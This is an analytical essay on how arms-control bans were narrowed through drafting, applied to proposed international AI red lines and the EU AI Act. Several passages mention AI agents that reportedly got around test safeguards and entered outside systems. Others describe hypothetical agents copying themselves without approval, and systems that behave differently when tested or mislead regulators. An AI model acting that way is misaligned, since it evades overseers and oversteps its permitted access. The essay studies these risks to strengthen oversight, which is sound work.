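Supporters of small first steps point out that a treaty brings regular meetings, officials whose job is to apply it, and a text to amend. A government that accepts that some weapons are intolerable also finds it harder to claim that its choice of weapons is purely its own business. Opponents reply that diplomats and the public have limited patience for any one subject. Once a weak treaty exists, governments can say they have dealt with the problem, and the weapons left out begin to look approved.

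Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States may comply perfectly with a treaty because it requires them to give up nothing they wanted to keep, so a good compliance record is poor evidence of success.

Treaties that demand more tend to attract fewer countries. Suppose three countries would give up at most 10, 30 and 60 percent of their stocks of some weapon. A treaty that needs all three can demand only 10 percent, while the two more willing countries could agree on 30 percent without the third. Which treaty removes more weapons depends on how many each country owns. If the most reluctant country has nearly all of them, the 10 percent treaty removes more.

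In a 1998 article, the same three scholars argued that a treaty that starts with few members and demanding obligations, and admits others later, can end up more demanding than one that starts with everybody, because reluctant founding members can hold back each later improvement. The Convention's consensus rule makes this problem worse, since a single reluctant party can block a change. Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that there need not be a trade-off between broad membership and demanding obligations if members can accept different levels of obligation.

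Governments can ratify human rights treaties without changing how they behave. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Oona Hathaway (2002) compared the records of 166 countries and found that those that had ratified often behaved no better than those that had not, and sometimes worse. She suggested, among other explanations, that ratification can relieve the pressure on a government to change. To judge the treaties' effect, she would have needed to know how the same governments would have behaved without them, which she couldn't easily tell from her data. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) also found many empty promises, but better practice in countries with strong links to international campaign groups.

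That second finding supports the idea that public commitments can later constrain the governments that made them. In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act, whose human rights pledges they do not seem to have expected to matter. Dissidents then set up groups to monitor compliance with those pledges. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig calls the general mechanism "rhetorical entrapment". It works only when a government promises more than it does. Critics can make little use of China's five features, since no Chinese weapon is known to have them all. They can make much more use of China's statement that people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time.

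### Gas shells in 1899

At the International Peace Conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between the parties, and lapsed if an outsider joined the war. No army had such a shell in service at the time. Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, gave that as one of his reasons for voting against the ban.

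The wording left two large gaps. It did not cover shells that also did harm by explosion or shrapnel, since gas was not their "sole object", or gas released by any means other than a projectile. Britain, which joined in 1907, may not have noticed how much the word "sole" narrowed the ban. Its letter of accession, printed by the UK Foreign Office (1907), quotes the promise without that word.

Germany used both gaps. Its first chemical shells of the First World War also carried shrapnel or explosive, and near Ypres on 22 April 1915 its troops released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches. German officials cited the text in their defence. The following month, a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the terms covered only projectiles, but thought the gas was "obviously"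 what the drafters had meant to stop (Hansard, 1915). He was probably right about their purpose, but both sides went on to use gas on a large scale, and it killed around 90,000 soldiers by common estimates.

The ban later widened. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped both limits and prohibited the use in war of poisonous gases and similar materials, however an army delivered them. It covered only use, and many parties reserved the right to use such weapons in retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also prohibited making and keeping the weapons.

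The gas treaties are the best historical case for the first step, but they are not very encouraging. The first and last were 94 years apart, and the first failed completely when war came. It is also unclear whether the 1899 declaration caused the later widening. The negotiators of 1925 had recent memories of gas casualties, and they could build on a much older rule against poison. A note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the declaration as only a particular application of that rule.

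### Undetectable fragments and the seabed

The Convention's first protocol is a single sentence, included in the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) among the texts that came out of two years of negotiation. It prohibits weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. No army was known to rely on such a weapon. The phrase "primary effect" also exempts plastic-cased mines that kill mainly by blast, although their plastic fragments may be just as hard for a surgeon to find.

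In the decades since, the states parties have not widened the class of weapons that the ban on fragments covers. They extended the ban to civil wars in 2001, but through an amendment that applied to the whole Convention.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons, or other weapons of mass destruction, on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. It also covers installations specifically designed to store, test or launch them. The nuclear powers had no such weapons there. They had put their missiles in submarines, which are harder to find and which the treaty does not restrict. The Soviet Union had first proposed removing all military installations from the seabed, but the United States refused because it had listening devices there to track Soviet submarines.

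The parties to the Seabed Treaty promised to continue negotiating further measures against an arms race on the ocean floor. They held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 but added no new prohibition.

No government has openly broken the Seabed Treaty or the fragments protocol, so both bans could be counted as successes. They may also be an easy precaution against someone's future bad idea. But they seem to have prohibited almost nothing, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned against admiring this kind of compliance. The two bans also don't seem to have done harm by legitimising the weapons they left out. Governments never needed the Seabed Treaty to justify missile submarines, and it would be hard to show that the fragments protocol made any other weapon more acceptable.

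### The laser protocol that China cites

China has named the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as its model since 2016. China could claim to be following a respected precedent if that protocol also banned nothing that anyone was making, but the comparison is much less helpful to China if the protocol banned real weapons.

Most governments at first took blinding laser weapons for science fiction. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, hardly anyone was interested, according to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Louise Doswald-Beck writes as a participant, since she was a lawyer for the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts on the weapons and campaigned for the ban. She attributes much of the later interest to two weapons that came close to production in 1995.

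One was the Chinese ZM-87, a "Portable Laser Disturber" that the arms maker Norinco advertised at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring. In its sales leaflet, Norinco wrote that one of the laser's major applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and that the beam could also damage optical sensors. According to the specifications quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the laser weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod and could injure the naked eye two to three kilometres away.

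The other was the American Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the US Army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the Army awarded a contract for 50 prototypes, as part of a programme expected to buy about 2,500.

Article 1 of the protocol prohibits states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". It protects only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The ZM-87, as Norinco itself described it, was almost certainly such a weapon. The company could have argued that "injure" did not mean "blind permanently", but not very convincingly for a laser of that power.

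The words "or as one of their combat functions" matter because the ZM-87 had a second use against sensors. The American delegation had proposed only "specifically designed", which it said would cover a weapon with several functions. France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", a reading that would have repeated the mistake of 1899. The Red Cross argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the delegates agreed to write the broader meaning into the text.

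The American laser is a harder case. The Pentagon said it was meant to find and destroy optical equipment. Article 1's limit to unenhanced vision came from a Pentagon policy statement of 1 September 1995, which Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had written to protect the laser. A laser aimed at a soldier with binoculars blinds the soldier without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that such blinding would be deliberate, so the protocol's exception for "incidental or collateral" effects would not cover it. But Article 1 might still not have covered a weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars.

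The United States cancelled the system anyway. The Army received the order to stop on 5 October, the day delegates in Vienna finished the text, and the Pentagon announced the cancellation a week later. Norinco also appeared to have taken the ZM-87 off the market. So the ban affected at least one weapon that its wording arguably did not cover, which is the kind of effect that supporters of narrow bans as a first step hope for.

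The protocol on blinding lasers probably required little sacrifice, and less than a list of cancelled weapons suggests. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one, and Defense Secretary William Perry found little support for them among senior officers. Still, armies had to give up weapons that companies were ready to sell them.

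Ten states wanted the protocol to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification. The conference recorded that states could return to the question, and recognized the need for a "total prohibition". Three decades later, states have not broadened the protocol, which still bans only use and transfer.

Manufacturers also adapted. In July 1998, as the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the United States appeared to be modifying some of the earlier weapons into "dazzlers", meant to blind only temporarily. *China: Military is equipped with blinding laser weapons*, an article on a laser-safety website, reports that in December 2015 a Chinese military newspaper described "home-made blinding laser weapons" in Chinese service. The article says this appears to violate the protocol. It may, but the report is secondhand, and the word translated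 as "blinding" may mean "dazzling".

China's conduct in the 1995 negotiations on blinding lasers is a point in its favour. It had said little about lasers before the conference, yet it agreed to negotiate a ban that covered a Chinese product. It also opposed a German draft that would have prohibited only orders to blind people, because the draft would not have covered a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative.

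China's autonomous weapons proposal resembles the laser protocol in being an early ban, limited mainly to use, on something that many people find repugnant, but it defines the weapon differently. Under the protocol, one forbidden purpose makes a laser weapon unlawful, whatever else it can do. Doswald-Beck records that nobody in Vienna suggested defining the weapon by its technical characteristics. China's definition lists five features, most of them technical, and covers only weapons that have all five. The protocol also requires armed forces to take precautions with every other laser they use. A proposal that followed this model would ban weapons designed, as one of their functions, to attack people without human control, including some already on sale.

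### The cluster munitions protocol of 2011

Cluster munitions scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians decades later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states led by Norway negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), bans nearly all of them. The United States had opposed negotiating on cluster munitions within the CCW but reversed its position in 2007 in reaction to Norway's initiative, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. An early proposal for a CCW protocol failed in November 2008. It would have allowed the use of every existing cluster munition for up to 20 years, and 25 states called it unacceptable (Human Rights Watch, 2008).

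Jesus Domingo, a Philippine diplomat, revived the talks in 2010 with a draft that would ban older stocks. By the Review Conference of November 2011, his draft divided the weapons by age and by whether they had a safeguard, such as a self-destruct device for unexploded bombs.

| Cluster munition | Under the chair's draft |
|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned at once |
| Made in 1980 or later, without the required safeguard | Transfers banned at once; use could continue for up to 12 years |
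| Made in 1980 or later, with the safeguard | Lawful indefinitely, under restrictions |

Arguing for the protocol, Phillip Spector, who led the American delegation, told the conference that countries unwilling to join the 2008 treaty held 85 to 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions. The protocol's ban on older cluster munitions would cover more than 2 million of the roughly 6 million in American stocks, more than the 2008 treaty had prohibited for all its members combined (Spector (2011), in *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*). Ukraine said it would lose more than 60 percent of its 700,000 tons of cluster munitions.

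Critics doubted that the producers were giving up much. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reported that observers thought American policy already met the draft's requirements and in some respects exceeded them. In 2008 the Pentagon had decided that after 2018 it would no longer use any cluster munition with a failure rate above 1 percent. A campaigner told IPS, a news agency, that most of the older weapons no longer existed and that recent attacks had involved newer ones. Russia replied that complying would cost the producers billions of dollars.

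The proposed cluster bomb protocol exempted the weapons that were doing the harm. Human Rights Watch (2011) named two kinds of bomblet that would remain lawful: the M85, which had been used in Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia, and the 9N210, which had been used in Georgia. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain* reports that a UN official thought many of the unexploded bomblets in Kosovo would also be exempt. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, complained that in exchange for giving up old stocks, the producers wanted a "seal of approval for continued use" of the rest.

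Opponents also feared that the protocol would undermine the 2008 treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) warned that states had never before adopted a humanitarian instrument weaker than an existing one on the same subject. France, a party to the 2008 treaty, thought this fear exaggerated. Its delegate, Eric Danon, argued that regulating something does not always legitimise it, just as a ceiling on emissions does not amount to approval of pollution up to that level. Israel argued that countries outside the 2008 treaty had no specific restrictions on these weapons, so for them the protocol could only be an improvement.

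Spector promised that the draft would "evolve and grow stronger over time", and it included a commitment to try to agree on further provisions at later conferences. Lord Elton, a British parliamentarian speaking for the Cluster Munition Coalition, compared such words to paint on a ship, which may hide the rust but does not change how it sails (Elton (2011), in *Lord Elton addresses cluster bomb talks on behalf of CMC*). The Seabed Treaty's promise of further negotiations gives his doubts some support.

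On the last afternoon, Friday 25 November, Spector answered the charge that the protocol authorized the use of cluster munitions by offering to delete several references to use, so that the text would regulate other matters. After delegates had considered this for 50 minutes, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states and rejected the new text, which in their view would no longer "prohibit or regulate any form of use". When the president asked whether anyone opposed adoption, Honduras was surprised by the question, since it was one of the 50 states that had just rejected the text. The president deleted the decision from the final document (the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011)).

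Some states outside the 50 also had doubts. Switzerland wanted a protocol but found this one too weak to support. Ireland's government later told parliament that it had seen value in binding countries outside the 2008 treaty, but only through a text compatible with that treaty (Oireachtas 2012). China was among the producers that at least tacitly supported the draft, though the record of that last meeting contains no Chinese statement.

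Danon called the refusal a gamble that stigma alone would restrain the countries that had not joined the 2008 treaty. The results are mixed. More than 110 states are now parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not, and Lithuania withdrew in 2025. In 2017 the Pentagon abandoned its deadline to stop using unreliable cluster munitions. In 2023 it sent Ukraine cluster shells with a failure rate it estimated at up to 2.35 percent.

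If the United States had ratified the chair's draft, its ban on transferring munitions without a safeguard might have prevented that. A later administration changed the policy that had made the protocol look redundant in 2011, so the draft was stricter in practice than its critics could have known. But they were right about what it left out. The protocol would have left Russia free to use bomblets of the 9N210 family, which investigators have found in Ukraine since Russia's 2022 invasion.

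### What separated the bans that grew

Written promises of later improvement made no visible difference. The parties to the Seabed Treaty promised further negotiations but added nothing to the ban, and the parties to the laser protocol never returned to the production ban they had set aside. The Hague gas declaration contained no such promise, yet it was the only one of these bans that broader treaties later replaced.

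Gas had many victims, and their suffering made the gaps in the treaty text impossible to defend. Lasers had very few, but campaigners could name weapons on the market, and the Red Cross and groups of blinded veterans were ready to campaign. No one was making seabed missiles or weapons that wound with undetectable fragments, so no one had a particular reason to ask for a wider ban.

The bans that mattered also rested on principles simpler and broader than their wording. Most people can understand that armies should not poison or deliberately blind their enemies. After the United States endorsed the principle against blinding, it would have been awkward for it to build a weapon that complied with the ban's wording but violated that principle.

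China's proposal has some of these advantages. Many people already object to machines that kill without human control, and an active campaign opposes them. But China's wording does not reflect that objection, because it permits such a machine if it is selective or does not learn. States might still widen the ban after a war in which autonomous weapons outside it killed many people, which is roughly how the ban on gas grew. That possibility would be a poor reason to adopt the narrow version first.

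The states that refused the cluster munitions protocol in 2011 already had a stronger treaty to protect, but there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. A narrow ban would therefore not lower an existing treaty standard, and the case for refusing it depends more on whether states could otherwise get something better.

Four bans and one failed protocol are far too few to establish a rule. They are also hand-picked, and other examples would suggest different conclusions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with a partial cut in a few chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and within three years its parties had agreed to phase them out entirely. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but its parties went on testing underground for decades, and the comprehensive ban adopted in 1996 has still not entered into force.

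## Whether a state could endorse an AI red line in the same way

The drafting choices that made China's ban so narrow are not specific to weapons, and a government could make the same ones in an agreement on AI. It might even find this easier, because most proposed AI red lines are only a sentence or two long and nobody has yet settled the details that determine what they cover.

### The red lines that scientists and campaigners propose

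The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss the dangers of advanced AI. At one in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five limits, published as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under them, no AI system should:

- have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist
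- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

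The scientists wanted to coordinate governments, not to write a treaty, so they left some of the wording general. For example, somebody would have to decide when an increase in power is "undue". The first limit is more precise, and it also covers an AI system that builds another at least as capable as itself. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organization FAR.AI, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and the officials expressed enthusiasm. Because the list is so general, their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

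The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on people's harmful uses of AI from red lines on harmful behaviour by AI systems. A ban on autonomous weapons restricts a use, but the limit on self-copying restricts a behaviour, so a system could cross that limit without anyone deciding that it should.

In September 2025 two research groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. They ask governments to agree on red lines and put them into effect, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but it gives examples. One would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human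 authorization.

That example names the acts it would forbid, development and deployment, whereas the scientists in Beijing wrote only that no system should have the ability. But it is also looser than the Beijing wording, because it exempts small improvements and drops the requirement for human assistance. A system could therefore do all the copying by itself once a person had authorized it.

Some of the campaign's other examples are also narrow, and nobody would attribute that to bad faith. The one on autonomous weapons covers deployment and use but not development. The one on persuasion applies only when an AI system is more persuasive than human experts and someone is using it to manipulate large populations simultaneously. It would not cover a system that was only as persuasive as a skilled propagandist, however many people the system reached. Campaigners who want strong rules evidently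 also write definitions that require several conditions to be met at once, probably because they are describing the worst case they can imagine.

Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. The campaign planned for states to endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, define them at a UN meeting in July, and start treaty negotiations by December. Its own account of its progress describes six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries, but no red line that governments adopted as a result. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

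### What governments had endorsed by November 2026

Most of what governments agreed on about AI in 2026 contains no prohibition, narrow or broad. On 21 September, 22 political leaders issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked states to explore a UN institution that would convene governments when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds. The call did not specify the thresholds, and the leaders of the United States and China were not among the 22 (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). Later that week the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Neither announcement mentions any limits, and the two governments use different names for the technology, which the White House calls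 "super intelligence".

The Paris declaration of 9 November comes closer. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to mechanisms for shutting down "model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. This commits them to having an off switch, but it does not forbid anyone to run a system that the switch might fail to stop. The words "within their control" also leave out the case that worries people most, a copy of the system running on somebody else's computers.

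The companies also promise to support independent evaluation, but only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to keep evaluators out could plausibly claim to comply. CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that it set no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

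On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in Shenzhen that is the nearest thing to a new red line between their countries. It is known mainly from a television interview that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes it in three ways:

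1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
2. AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
3. No "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

The first version is a broad commitment, which would cover a drone choosing whom to shoot. The second covers only what is major. Under the third, a general satisfies the rule by ordering an offensive, and the weapons may then pick their own targets for weeks. No army is known to want a machine to start its offensives, so neither country would give up anything by agreeing to this version.

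It would be unfair to treat Bessent's remarks as a carefully drafted text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account is different again. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), relaying Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". But Bessent's remarks show how quickly a principle can narrow when an official restates it, even with no sign of intent to deceive. The clearest red line that both countries have endorsed is probably still the 2024 principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

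A government can also get credit without endorsing any wording. The Global Call lists China's premier, Li Qiang, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, although Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Campaigners against autonomous weapons similarly counted China as a supporter of a ban in 2018.

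### Five ways to empty a red line

The weapons talks supply five drafting moves. China required several conditions at once, and wrote some of them in absolute terms. It limited the ban to weapons that were already unlawful, offered in 2018 to ban their use but not their development, and let each state decide how to regulate the rest. Suppose that governments began with an article on self-copying AI that combined the Beijing wording with the campaign's:

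> No state shall develop, deploy or use, or allow others to develop, deploy or use, an AI system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

**Joint conditions.** A delegate could reasonably ask for the article to read "copy *and* improve itself, causing serious harm", but that wording would exempt a system that spreads to thousands of computers without improving, as well as harmless software. The delegate's concern would be that ordinary software copies itself constantly. Backup programs do, and an AI agent may start several instances of itself to share a long task. The delegate would therefore argue that copying is dangerous only when the copies also become more capable and do damage.

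"Explicit human approval" is vague. If an engineer tells an AI agent on Monday to improve a model and looks at the result on Friday, it is unclear whether the engineer approved each change the agent made in between. Researchers have not settled what meaningful approval would consist of, and a delegate could offer to remove the uncertainty with absolute wording, such as "without any human involvement at any stage". That wording is clearer, but it exempts every existing AI system, since people trained them all and switched them on. China's phrase about the "entire process" exempts existing weapons in the same way.

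**Overlap with existing law.** To protect legitimate research, the delegate might limit the article to systems that copy themselves by gaining unlawful access to computers. Most countries already make such access a crime. The overlap is less complete than it is for indiscriminate weapons, because computer crime usually requires a person who intended it, and there may be no such person if an AI agent acted by itself. A red line that made the developer responsible could therefore add to existing law, but it would still not cover a system that copied itself onto servers it had paid to rent.

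Deleting "develop" and "deploy", so that the article bans only use, does more damage here than in a weapons treaty. A stored missile does no harm until someone fires it, but an AI system could copy itself out of a laboratory during a test, before anyone had put it to use. The deletion also makes it natural to define a breach by what a system does instead of what it can do, and a test showing that a system could copy itself would then no longer establish a breach.

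**Self-judgment.** Finally, the delegate adds "as determined by that state in the light of its national circumstances". Such phrases are common. The A Coruña declaration on military AI, which 35 countries signed in February 2026, calls for them to share information on oversight only "where consistent with national security" (Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*). The scientists' proposal also relies partly on national judgment. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed in Venice later in 2024, would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. This is sensible, because a domestic regulator may be the only body with the legal power to inspect a company. The statement also adds an international body that could set standards and verify how states apply them, without which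 each state would judge its own companies.

After all five changes, the article reads:

> No state shall use an AI system that, without any human involvement at any stage, gains unlawful access to computers and copies and improves itself there, causing serious harm, as determined by that state in light of its national circumstances.

A government that signed this could truthfully announce that it had agreed to ban self-replicating AI, even though none of its companies would have to change anything.

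### Checking both versions against the 2026 incidents

According to the Hindustan Times, the leaders who issued the September call said that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. The table compares the two articles on incidents of that general kind and on four hypothetical cases.

| Case | First article | Emptied article |
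|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2026: an AI agent gets around the safeguards of a test and enters an outside system without permission | Not covered unless the agent could also copy or improve itself | Not covered |
| Hypothetical: the same agent leaves a working copy of itself on the outside system | Covered | Not covered: people started the test, and the copy is no better than the original |
| Hypothetical: told to improve a model, an agent builds a stronger successor and nobody reviews the changes | Disputed: depends on whether the instruction was approval | Not covered |
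| Hypothetical: an agent starts extra instances of itself in its developer's data centre to finish a task | Covered if nobody approved it, though few people would want this | Not covered |
| Hypothetical: with no human involvement at all, a system breaks into computers, copies and improves itself there and causes serious harm while a state is using it | Covered | Covered, if the state agrees |

The emptied article covers roughly as little as China's weapons ban. It applies only to an imaginary system, and its last condition contradicts itself, because a state that uses a system is involved with it.

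The incidents, as described, would not have breached the first article, because a system that breaks into a computer has not necessarily copied itself. They would still have been good reason to investigate, since a system that can reach outside computers has somewhere to put a copy. The Beijing limit on cyberattacks fits the incidents better, but it concerns attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and a developer could argue that an intrusion caught early shows no ability to do that much damage. A government could sincerely adopt either limit and still find that the year's most alarming events fell outside it.

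The five moves would not weaken the first article equally. Absolute wording alone would make it ban nothing, because a human is always involved at some stage. Self-judgment could have the same effect in practice, since a state could apply any of the other four moves later when it interpreted the text. Limiting the article to use would weaken it less, because it would still cover a system that a company sold to the public and that then copied itself without approval.

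Undoing a single move would not fix the second article either. For instance, if an international body judged compliance instead of the state, it would still find that no system had operated without any human involvement.

### The same moves in the EU's AI Act

Binding law written by democracies also contains these features. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists prohibited practices, the first of which concerns manipulation. The ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

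In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission confirmed that a practice must meet all the conditions at once, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. China's definition also requires every condition to be met. A shopping assistant that tricks thousands of people into small purchases they regret might fall outside the EU definition because no one suffers significant harm. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices requires less harm and may well forbid the same trick.

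The Commission's guidelines also give a good example of a system the ban would cover, a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious illness, even if the provider intended none of it. A company could build that chatbot today, so the ban is not empty. Its conditions are successive steps in one kind of wrong, so a system that meets the first may well meet the others, whereas China's five features are independent of one another. The conditions also include several alternatives, so the ban can cover a system that has the relevant effect without having it as an objective, or one that is likely to cause harm but has not yet done so.

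The Act's general provisions narrow its prohibitions in two other ways. Article 5 applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act also excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army that used such a system to manipulate a foreign population would not breach Article 5, whatever harm resulted.

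The Act excludes military systems because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Under the Commission's strict reading of "exclusively", a company that sells the same persuasion system to an army and an advertising agency must still obey the Act in its civilian business. The Act's preamble states that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That may be right in principle, but in practice it leaves the matter to talks like those that have been going on in Geneva since 2014.

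Article 5 differs most from the emptied red line in that the parties it binds do not decide for themselves what it prohibits. National authorities enforce the ban, courts can overrule them, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A narrow prohibition backed by courts and fines can restrain more conduct than a broad one that each party interprets for itself.

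### Where AI differs from weapons

A government may fear its own AI systems in a way it seldom fears its own missiles, because an AI system that copied itself beyond anyone's control would be as much a threat to the country that built it as to that country's rivals. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs sees mutual risk reduction as a pragmatic starting point for great powers to regulate AI safety. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing fits this idea. Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

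This fear makes hollow endorsement less attractive, at least for red lines about loss of control, because a government that believed in the danger would gain little from a text that left it in place. But the government might be more afraid of falling behind. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Such a government may want a red line that is strict for its rival's laboratories but interpreted leniently for its own, which would be possible if it judged its own compliance. The fear also gives governments no reason to support strict red lines on mass surveillance or manipulation, where the system does what the government wants.

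Most of the developers that a red line would bind are private companies. A government gives up less by restricting a company than by restricting its army, so it should be readier to accept a strict text. Endorsement is also easy because a minister can sign at a summit and leave enforcement to a regulator who, years later, may be reluctant to stop the country's most valuable company. Exempting the armed forces makes signing easier still. On balance, private ownership probably makes it easier for a state to endorse a red line without enforcing it, unless other countries can enforce it themselves. They have some power to do so, because AI companies want to sell abroad. The Beijing scientists proposed making access to global markets conditional on national rules that meet agreed standards, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has made a similar argument for the Paris principles.

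Testing makes it harder for a state to endorse an AI red line that bans almost nothing. Evaluators can put an AI system on an isolated network, give it the files and tools it would need to copy itself, and see whether it succeeds. Governments could do this before agreeing on a text, to find out whether the wording covers any existing system. No comparable test can show that a weapon will develop abilities "exceeding human expectations" before it does so.

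The advantage depends on access and on honest results. Two evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it is "able" to copy itself, because the answer may depend on how well its developer guards the files. A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. The Beijing scientists seem to have foreseen this, since their fifth red line concerns AI systems that mislead designers and regulators about the other four. The incidents of 2026, in which systems circumvented test safeguards, suggest that the problem is practical. Still, even imperfect tests would make it much harder for a state to maintain that its red line covered something when it did not.

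AI definitions also age much faster than definitions of weapons. The Global Call cites an expert forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI systems that can replicate and spread across the internet by themselves. A red line that covers no system when governments sign it might cover several within two years, even if its wording stayed the same. The condition that a system must both copy and improve itself could stop excluding systems as they became capable of both. The requirement that no human be involved at any stage would still exclude them, because people would have built them and switched them on.

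Rapid change also gives governments a respectable reason for vague terms. The Global Call's "significantly" may describe one degree of improvement this year and a much larger one next year. A treaty that needs consensus for every amendment cannot adapt that quickly, but national authorities can revise a definition in weeks. A state that wanted to preserve its freedom to act could therefore ask, on technical grounds, to judge for itself what the terms cover, and other governments would find it difficult to refuse.

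## How drafters can stop a prohibition from being narrowed to nothing

Five changes narrowed the red line on self-copying AI until it banned almost nothing: requiring several conditions to be met together, using absolute wording, overlapping with existing law, covering only use, and letting each party judge itself. Each has a remedy, and most of the remedies are already in force in some treaty. Each remedy also has drawbacks, because a text that is harder to evade tends to attract fewer signatures or cover things nobody wanted to ban. Drafters have to choose which of these drawbacks they can accept.

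### Conditions for escaping a ban

China's proposal and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions each contain a list of five features. China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it had all five. Under Article 2(2)(c) of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a weapon that scatters explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it has all of these:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
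- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out.

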